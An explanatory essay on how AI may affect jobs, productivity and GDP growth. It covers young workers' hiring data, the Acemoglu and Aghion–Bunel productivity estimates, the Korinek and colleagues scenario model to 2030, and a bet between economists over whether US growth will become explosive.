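Suppose a firm has 100 employees, of whom 15 leave each year. It normally replaces all of them, and 10 of the new hires are aged 22 to 25. AI then takes over the work of three people. The firm could hire 12 replacements instead of 15, without dismissing anyone. Its total employment would fall by 3%, but if all three of the hires it didn't make would have been aged 22 to 25, its hiring of young people would fall by 30%. That makes young people's hiring a much more sensitive measure of displacement than total employment.

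The firm could also hire all 15 and give its staff other things to do, such as answering customers faster or taking on more orders. AI would still have displaced three people's work, but the payroll would not change.

Employment can also fall without AI displacing any work. Hiring and departures have both slowed in the United States since 2022 for every age group, which hurts people looking for a first job but protects those who already have one. The slowdown may hurt beginners in exposed occupations most, because many of these occupations require a degree and so hire most of their beginners at 22 or later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree.

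Expectations can also reduce employment before AI does any of the work. An employer may leave a vacancy unfilled because AI might be able to do the job next year. Economists might correctly attribute the missing job to AI, but it would not help them estimate the share of work AI has displaced.

### What would identify AI as the cause

The clearest evidence would come from comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their need for staff. If AI was replacing entry-level workers, firms should hire fewer of them after adopting it, mainly for the tasks they gave to AI, and their output should not fall. If output fell too, weak demand would be a more likely explanation.

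Firms don't adopt AI at random. A growing company may buy AI and hire more people, while a struggling one may buy it to cut costs. Adoption can also affect firms that don't use AI, for example by taking away their customers, which makes those firms a poor comparison group. The firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so the Stanford economists couldn't match them to outside data on AI use and could only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least. But the states with the most AI use probably also have more technology companies and more remote work.

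Jobs with high AI exposure but little remote work, or the reverse, could help show whether AI or remote work is reducing young workers' employment. AI could speed up the work of bank tellers and receptionists, but they mostly have to be present. Family therapists and lawyers can often work from home and have relatively low AI exposure. Employment should be falling among young tellers but not young therapists if AI is responsible, and the opposite should hold if remote work is.

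In ADP's records, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations whether or not people could do the work from home, so remote work alone wouldn't explain the difference. However, only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the least exposed group, so the comparison depends on a limited range of jobs.

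## A model that turns the share of tasks automated into growth and unemployment

Economists use models to estimate how much output or total employment should change when AI takes over a given amount of work. Payroll records can't show this, although they can show that firms are hiring fewer young programmers. Several of the models start from the same short formula, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is therefore over the values of a few numbers.

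### Hulten's theorem

The formula follows from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the proportional saving multiplied by that activity's share of spending. If haircuts account for 1% of output and hairdressers find a way to provide them for 10% less, productivity rises by about 0.1%. The theorem is accurate for small changes in an efficient economy.

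To apply it to AI, Korinek and colleagues multiply four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected share × fraction of instances done with AI × saving on each instance

The model needs the labour share because the affected share covers only work that people did before AI, and wages are only part of total costs. The used share is the affected share times the fraction of instances.

Automating a task can save much less than the wage of the worker replaced. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm that switches a task to machines as soon as they cost no more than workers gains nothing from the switch itself. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' annual rate of improvement is at least three percentage points higher across the sectors they studied.

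### A tenfold disagreement

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the theorem to argue that AI's effects on the economy would be modest. According to the abstract of the earlier working paper, which has the same title, AI would raise TFP by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post of the same name, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the first draft's figure of 0.71 percentage points would have been plausible as an annual estimate.

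Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two sets of inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those on which AI would be profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
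| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

The largest difference is in the share of tasks exposed to AI. The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks one at a time. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities each occupation requires. Another study that rated tasks found 18.5% in rich countries, so the 60% reflects a different method rather than newer evidence. The 60% is also a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is about the same.

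Both papers take the second input from a study of computer vision. The study found that at current costs, American firms would profit from using AI for only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for a whole decade assumes AI never gets cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had been, the share rises to about 50% in ten years. If costs halve every year, it rises to about 80%. Neither figure is much use for estimating the share for language models, which do different work.

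To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged the gains from two experiments, 14% for customer service agents and 40% for analysts. Aghion and Bunel used 25% for the agents, because the agents' gain grew over the first few months, and added a study in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left that study out because it tested a single, narrowly defined task.

The labour share has little effect on the estimate. Aghion and Bunel say they took their labour share of 57% from the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper. Lowering it to 53.5%, with the other inputs unchanged, reduces the estimate from 0.71% to 0.66%, which probably explains why Acemoglu's estimate fell after the first draft.

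Each choice is defensible, but their differences multiply. Aghion and Bunel's estimates of the extra productivity growth range from 0.07 percentage points a year, with the lowest plausible value of every input, to 1.24, with the highest. As a check, they also compared AI with earlier technologies. If AI raised productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 points a year. If it matched computers in the United States around 2000, it would add 0.8.

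Multiplying Acemoglu's first two inputs gives a forecast that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, the figure listed in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of published estimates. Korinek and colleagues estimate that the used share is already 1.4% in mid-2026. This is consistent with the forecast but would leave room for only about a threefold increase by the mid-2030s. The studies behind both sets of inputs tested AI that is now several generations old.

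### The five inputs of the Anthropic Institute's model

Korinek and colleagues build the formula into a larger model of the American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which published the model, belongs to an AI developer with a commercial interest in how people view AI's economic effects. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, but the company didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. In July 2026, Acemoglu and more than 200 other economists, executives and researchers had called for research on AI's likely economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

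A scenario in the model consists mainly of assumptions about five quantities:

1. The affected share.
2. The fraction of instances of those tasks that people or firms do with AI.
3. The saving on each of those instances.
4. The fraction of those instances that AI does outright, without a worker.
5. The number of new tasks for people per task that AI automates.

The first three determine the productivity gain. In the middle scenario for the start of 2030, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the instances, and the saving is 0.45. For every $100 of output, $60 goes to wages. Affected tasks account for $18 of that, and instances done with AI for $7.20. A saving of 0.45 on $7.20 is $3.24, so the economy gets about 3% more from the same workers and machines:

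0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This slightly overstates the gain, and the exact solution is 2.9%. The saving is in logarithms, so 0.45 means the cost of an instance falls by 36%, so a dollar buys 57% more of it. Spending also shifts away from tasks that have become cheap, which reduces the benefit of making them cheaper still.

The last two inputs don't appear in the productivity formula, because a dollar saved counts the same whether a worker uses AI or a machine replaces the worker. They determine how much work people lose:

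displaced share = used share × fraction done outright × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

In the middle scenario, AI does three quarters of the instances of the tasks it automates outright, and one new task appears for every four automated. The displaced share is therefore 12% × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7%.

### How a 3% productivity gain becomes 8% more GDP

In the middle scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, well over twice the productivity gain. Most of the increase comes from new capital. When a firm replaces a clerk with software, it pays for computing instead of wages, and that computing requires new data centres. The country's capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Under standard growth accounting, the extra capital adds a little over five percentage points to output, productivity adds about three, and higher unemployment subtracts half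 a point.

Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy can add capital fairly easily by 2030, because investors around the world finance computing and builders can complete a data centre in a year or two. If capital responded to higher returns only a third as strongly as they assume, GDP in the most extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32% higher. The average wage would be 9% lower than without AI, instead of 10% higher, because most of the gain would go to the owners of scarce machines.

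### How displaced work becomes unemployment

The model divides occupations into cognitive ones, which AI affects, and all others, which it doesn't. As AI takes over cognitive work, firms need fewer people to do it. The economy also grows, which raises demand for workers in other occupations, such as electricians and nurses. If workers could change occupation instantly, everyone would still have a job, but three frictions prevent them from doing so.

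First, wages adjust slowly. In a year, the pay of cognitive workers moves only halfway to the level that would keep them all employed, and in the meantime firms lay people off. Second, switching to another kind of occupation is hard. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work in the other group is only 17% as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own, which fits government data in which about one in seven people who find a job change groups. The 17% figure falls to 8% in the middle scenario and 4% in the extreme one. Third, the growing occupations need time to recruit, so each month they advertise only some of the additional jobs they will need to fill.

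Unemployment rises when the cognitive occupations lose workers faster than other occupations absorb them. How fast other occupations would absorb these workers is largely a guess, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure it. One reason to expect difficulty is that only 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who find work take a job outside the cognitive occupations, compared with 28% for sales and office workers.

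### Three scenarios for 2030

The first table shows the assumptions for the start of 2030, along with the used and displaced shares that follow from them.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Used share | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving on each instance (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Fraction done outright by AI | 50% | 75% | 90% |
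| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Displaced share | 1% | 7% | 27% |

The second table shows the results. Growth rates are for the preceding twelve months.

| Result | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
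| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the model, compares this effect to that of the internet. In the substantial scenario, GDP growth exceeds the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing fast enough to double every 4.5 years. This is still slightly slower than Christiano's four-year doubling, and it applies to one country rather than the world.

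In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises only slightly, by less than one percentage point, while annual growth rises by more than three points. The labour share falls by about four points, nearly as much as it did in the four decades after 1980.

Unemployment could also stay low in the extreme scenario, which is much more disruptive. If wages adjusted immediately, overall unemployment would be 3.1%, lower than without AI, but cognitive workers would earn 42% less. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 15.2%, while cognitive workers who still had jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. Watching only the unemployment rate could therefore mean missing the displacement of more than a quarter of all work.

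High growth doesn't guarantee that workers as a group benefit either. In the extreme scenario, they get 45% of an economy that is 32% larger than it would be without AI. Their total income is therefore about 60% of GDP without AI (0.45 × 1.32), almost the same as they would have earned without it, and nearly all the additional output goes to owners of capital. Income from cognitive work is 31% lower, but other workers' gains roughly offset this. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would require a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined.

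### What the formula implies for mid-2026

All three scenarios start from the same used share in mid-2026, 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%. The following estimates are calculated from that share and the paper's other assumptions for each scenario, not measured.

| Scenario | Displaced share, mid-2026 | Cumulative TFP gain, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| Substantial | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Extreme | 1.3% | 0.4% |

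A gain of about 0.3% equals less than four months of ordinary TFP growth at 1% a year. It has built up gradually since 2024, so it would have added only a little over 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. National statistics can't reliably separate such a small contribution from the other things that affect productivity.

The labour share isn't much more informative at this stage. A displaced share between 0.35% and 1.3% would lower the labour share by less than one percentage point. The American labour share reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), but it was already falling before firms used chatbots. The official figure also can't be compared directly with the model's 60%, which is a conventional starting value.

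The saving may be the least certain input. The range of 0.30 to 0.45 comes from field trials and advanced firms. Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude is 1.6, which would mean AI cuts the cost of a task to a fifth. With that saving, the cumulative productivity gain in mid-2026 would be about 1%, or a full year of ordinary TFP growth, which would be easier to detect. This estimate is probably too high, because a transcript doesn't include the time people spend checking and correcting the result afterwards.

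### Why growth depends on the speed of adoption

Because the formula gives the *level* of productivity, AI adds to growth only while the share of tasks it is used for or the saving is rising. An economy in which AI has long done 30% of the work can grow more slowly than one in which AI's share has just risen from 2% to 4%.

Korinek and colleagues assume both the affected share and the fraction of instances follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. The next table shows the used share in between, calculated from the paper's curves.

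| Scenario | Mid-2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 17% | 30% |

In the substantial scenario, the used share rises from 7.1% to 12% during 2029, and the saving also rises slightly. By the formula, AI's contribution to the level of productivity rises from 1.8% to 3.2%, which adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth that year. If adoption and the saving then stopped rising, AI would add nothing to growth the following year, even though it would still do 12% of the work.

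Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs multiply to 30%, the same used share as in the extreme scenario. Aghion and Bunel spread the gain over ten years, which adds 0.68 points a year. The extreme scenario adds an average of 2.1 points a year over six years, by the MIT Stone Center's calculation, and more than six points in the last year. Part of the difference comes from the saving, which is twice as large in the extreme scenario. Most of the rest comes from faster adoption, concentrated in the last few years.

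The scenarios separate only after 2027 because their curves start from the same point and the used share is the product of two numbers that are both still small. If each doubles, the product quadruples, so a difference in pace has a much larger effect later. In January 2027, the extreme scenario implies a cumulative productivity gain of about 0.8%, compared with 0.3% in the modest one. A year later, the gains are 2.7% and 0.4%.

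A difference of more than two percentage points would be hard to miss, but half a point could easily go unnoticed. Korinek told Axios that it would become clear over the next year or two how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. Other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. A recession in 2027, for example, would make the extreme scenario harder to recognise.

### What American adults expect

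Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. To compare them with what people expect, they surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine business emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

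About a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. 39% expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40% thought it never would.

The median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do six of the eight tasks, but that people would use it for only 40% of what it could do. The median respondent also expected half of that use to be automation, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new kind of job. When the economists ran each person's answers through the model, the median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%.

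The public did not forecast those figures. Nobody was asked about GDP or unemployment, only 3,259 people answered all the necessary questions, and the model's remaining settings came from the substantial scenario.

The result also depends heavily on which survey question is used to estimate AI's capability. The answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030, but cognitive workers asked about their own jobs gave a median answer of 27% of working hours. Using that figure would reduce the affected share from 44% to about 17%, lower than in the modest scenario. Workers may underestimate how much of their own work AI could do, or the eight tasks may leave out the parts of a job that are hardest to hand over to AI.

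### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out robots, so AI affects only cognitive occupations and the affected share can never exceed 62.4%. The large wage gains for other workers depend on this assumption, because they come from a shortage of people to do work that machines can't. Advances in robotics would reduce that shortage and take away some of the jobs that displaced office workers move into. This is the main reason the scenarios stop in 2030.

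The model also leaves out the effect of job losses on demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to layoffs in businesses that have nothing to do with AI, so unemployment could be higher than in the table. It could also be lower, because the model doesn't count the demand that building data centres creates.

Some of the outside reviewers doubted that the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Whether they shrink depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, so extra demand takes up only half of the labour that AI saves in their model. Published estimates fall on both sides of one. If the elasticity were above one, demand for work that people do with AI's help would grow by more than the labour saved, and employment in that work could rise, though AI that did the work outright would still displace people.

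The most important omission is research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same criticism of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, arguing that a paper about AI's whole economic impact can't leave out the channels that could matter most. Even a moderate change, such as more fields making progress through large amounts of computing, could double productivity growth.

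The model by Korinek and colleagues includes research, but the additional research due to AI has little effect by 2030. AI raises GDP, a fixed share of GDP goes to research, and more research produces more ideas. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6% larger than without AI. The benefits of additional research take decades to build up, and research still requires physical work such as experiments.

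However, new ideas in the model don't improve AI itself. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, but the model doesn't calculate whether or how fast that would happen. Instead, the scenario accounts for self-improvement by assuming that the saving on each instance rises to 0.80 by 2030. The model can therefore show what such rapid progress would do to the economy, but its extreme result is not evidence that the progress will occur.

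More than one reviewer thought the model's estimate of how much AI could speed up technological progress is too low. Others thought the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment, and some thought the modest scenario is too low to match existing data.

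## A bet against explosive growth and the bottleneck argument behind it

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), by the economist Benjamin Moll, sets out a bet among five people on whether the American economy will soon grow about as fast as it does in the extreme scenario. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill win if real US GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win.

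MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. At odds of 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if the chance is 20%. This assumes that the money is worth the same to the winner in either case. A dollar may matter less to someone in an economy that has just grown 15%, so a person could put the chance somewhat above 20% and still turn down MacAskill's side of the bet. (MacAskill won't keep any winnings. Moll would pay them to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.)

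The parties use official quarterly figures and compare each quarter with the highest level reached in any quarter at least a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and stood at 104 a year later, it would have grown nearly 16% over the year, but only 4% under the bet. The population includes only humans, in case statisticians ever count AI systems too. The extreme scenario's 15.4% GDP growth is about 15% per person, close enough to the bet's threshold that the parties would have to wait for the government's third estimate.

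### The forecasts on each side

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) explain the reasoning behind the bet, although Alex Imas, also an economist, isn't a party to it. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline.

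Moll and Imas are responding to predictions from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year.

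MacAskill would win the bet only if growth reached the top of Amodei's range. If growth reached 12%, Amodei would have been right and Moll and Imas's essay wrong, but Moll would still win the bet.

Moll and Imas suggest choosing a level of income first and then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles its income in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, its income would be ten times as high after 15 years and a hundred times as high after 30. These figures show how much richer an economy would have to become to sustain double-digit growth, but they don't show that such growth is impossible. The bet also requires only one year of it.

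### Why growth could explode

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* also notes that an economy can't readily add workers as it adds machines, which holds growth back. If capital's share of income is one third and the economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Each further doubling of capital adds the same 26% but costs twice as much as the last, so investment alone can't sustain fast growth.

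If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output. Growth would then depend on how much the economy invests and how much its machines produce:

growth = share of output invested / (capital / annual output) − depreciation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume, in round numbers, that the American economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. With those values, a fully automated economy would grow at 0.20/2.5 − 0.05 = 3% a year, which isn't explosive.

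Under the formula, growth would rise to 11% if each machine produced twice as much, and to 27% if it produced four times as much. Forecasts of annual doublings assume that AI will be far more productive than ordinary capital. If $10,000 of chips could do $50,000 of work a year and nothing else was scarce, growth would be 80% a year, even with the chips losing a fifth of their value annually.

Trammell and Korinek describe this as capital that can "self-replicate". If AI also does research, capital can "self-improve". This speeds up growth further because more output allows more research, which makes the machines more productive.

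Moll and Imas accept that this can happen in theory. They say a slightly extended version of the growth model they teach undergraduates produces an explosion with innocuous-looking numbers. But they argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
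4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If the five were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 72% for there to be a 20% chance that all of them hold. But they aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also automate a lot of other work quickly.

### How fast automation would have to spread

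The first assumption is hardest to defend for physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that most jobs require acting in the physical world, and that people who predict explosive growth tend to be vague about how AI will take over those jobs. They mostly expect human-level AI to do a huge amount of robotics research. This helps only if progress in robotics is limited by brainpower rather than by real-world trials, which take time however clever the researcher is.

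However, one year of 15% growth may not require automating the whole economy. The extreme scenario reaches that rate by automating cognitive work alone, but the used share has to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years. The need for such fast adoption is therefore a more serious obstacle to winning the bet than the lack of robots.

### How the remaining work limits output

The second assumption concerns bottlenecks, where the part that is hardest to replace limits a whole process, however good the other parts are. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains this idea with Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, which was partly inspired by the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

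The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces one task with another when relative prices change. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, people do all of them, and the elasticity is 0.5. AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks free. Those tasks no longer hold back output, which raises it by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers, which raises output by the same factor again:

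output after / output before = 1 / (1 − *s*)²

The last column of the table shows how much AI adds to growth in a year when it makes a further 2% of all tasks free and the workers who did them move to other work.

| Tasks already free | Output if displaced workers stay idle (start = 1) | Output if they all move | Growth from freeing another 2% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 6% |
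| 50% | 2 | 4 | 9% |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 23% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 56% |

At this steady pace, growth stays moderate for decades and then rises sharply once few tasks remain. If output per person would grow 2% a year without AI, total growth wouldn't reach 15% until about two thirds of tasks were free, after more than 30 years.

The formula gives only the level of output, so growth also depends on how quickly tasks become free. Making 30% of tasks free doubles output, which adds less than 4% a year if it takes 20 years, but almost 20% a year if it takes four. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in Epoch AI's growth model, growth can exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, and exceeds 30% with about 50–70%. For MacAskill to win the bet, AI would have to make about 6% of the remaining human work free within a single year.

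These figures are upper limits because AI's work isn't free. If AI halved the labour needed for 30% of tasks, output would rise by 20% instead of doubling. If it cut that labour by 90%, output would rise by 58%.

Moving workers also takes time. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI made all cognitive labour free, assuming such labour accounts for a third of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output would rise by only 50% if no workers moved to other work, but it would double if the displaced workers doubled the amount of other labour. Software is about 2% of GDP, and making it free would raise GDP by only about 2%.

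### What changes if the elasticity is above one

If AI makes 30% of tasks ten times cheaper and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.6 and the share of spending on those tasks falls from 30% to 12%. With an elasticity of 2, output rises by a factor of 3.7 and their share of spending rises to 81%. If the tasks become a hundred times cheaper, output rises by a factor of 1.9 with the lower elasticity and 31 with the higher one.

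If the elasticity of substitution is above one, no task is essential, because people can replace whatever is scarce with more of what has become cheap. In the model, making even a few tasks free would then allow infinite output. Moll and Imas's second assumption is therefore largely a claim that the elasticity is above one, or that AI automates everything people want to buy.

History mostly supports an elasticity below one. Tim Harford's *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (2025) describes how farming, manufacturing, calculation and communication each became vastly more productive, while spending shifted towards healthcare, education and restaurant meals. He thinks another doubling of farm productivity would barely raise GDP. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and use 0.3 between tasks.

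Moll and Imas expect people to keep spending on messy jobs, services they want a person to provide, and things that need scarce physical inputs. This seems plausible for nursing or land. But past estimates can't show how people would spend if AI invented new products or replaced a scarce service with something quite different.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument for AI in 2017. Their model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Until then, growth depends on the tasks that are hard to improve, which Charles Jones calls "weak links". He and Tonetti have tried to estimate how long these tasks would hold growth back.

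In one version of their model, automation continues at its historical pace. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060, once AI has automated the last weak links.

If 5% of tasks always require people, growth can't explode in either case. It eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They suggest that people may still do some jobs for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

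The dates depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated over time, which they call "heroic". If automation in American private business was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes another objection. In the model, new ideas improve productivity in a fixed pattern across tasks, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. If nursing were one of the last scarce services, a robot nurse would be extremely valuable. That incentive makes a long delay at the last few tasks less likely, though it doesn't make those tasks easier to automate.

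### Buyers, investment and cyberattacks

The third assumption addresses an old worry about automation. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* recounts how the writer Martin Ford argued that workers are also firms' customers, so an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines take most of the jobs. But the money from selling the output is still somebody's income. Demand falls only if the machines' owners neither spend nor invest that income, perhaps because they see too few customers to justify another factory.

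If capital remained only as productive as it is today, the formula for a fully automated economy implies that 15% growth would require investing half of all output, compared with 20% now. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put AI investment at $380 billion in 2025 and note forecasts of roughly double that for 2026, or about 2.5% of American GDP. That is a lot for one technology, but only a small part of the extra 30% of output needed. If AI chips are much more productive than other capital, the economy would need to invest much less.

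The fourth assumption matters least for the bet. A cyberattack that stopped a tenth of the country's production for two weeks would reduce that quarter's output by about 1.5%. It would delay growth rather than prevent it, and the fast-growth side needs only one good quarter before 2034. Attacks would do more lasting damage if they made firms or governments unwilling to let AI run important systems.

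### Whether automated research would be enough

Because new ideas get harder to find, research effort must double every 13 years just to keep growth constant, according to a finding cited in Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to

research effort / (stock of ideas)³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate therefore takes eight times the research effort. If AI permanently made research effort ten times what it would otherwise have been, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 2.2 times as large. For growth to explode, research effort has to keep rising quickly as output grows.

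Research also has bottlenecks. AI can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but a clinical trial still takes years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises the disagreement among economists. Benjamin Jones argues that hard-to-improve research steps limit what AI can add, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if automation advances fast enough.

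Bazzichi and colleagues' own model suggests another way that automated research could disappoint. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for less time before a better one replaces it. Past a certain degree of automation, firms may choose safer, smaller improvements. One study that Bazzichi and colleagues cite found that natural scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%.

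This assumption isn't strictly necessary for the bet either. Without a research explosion, very productive machines and heavy investment could still produce one year of 15% growth, but sustaining that growth for decades would be much harder.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked for forecasts of average growth over five-year periods. The median forecast for annual American growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% in every group, while most official and private forecasts are close to 2%.

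Respondents also forecast growth if AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, by 2030 AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks and just as cheap and reliable, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Even if it happened, the experts expected growth of only about 4%. The table shows the medians for 2045–2049, with AI company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

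| Group | Respondents | Growth per year if AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

These answers suggest that most respondents would put the chance of 15% growth well below the bet's 20%. But a five-year average can be much lower than growth in one exceptional year. One year of 15% growth and four years of 3.3% average about 5.5% a year, which was the economists' median 90th-percentile forecast for 2025–2029 with rapid progress. The experts may also be unrepresentative, since only 147 of the 4,866 contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours.

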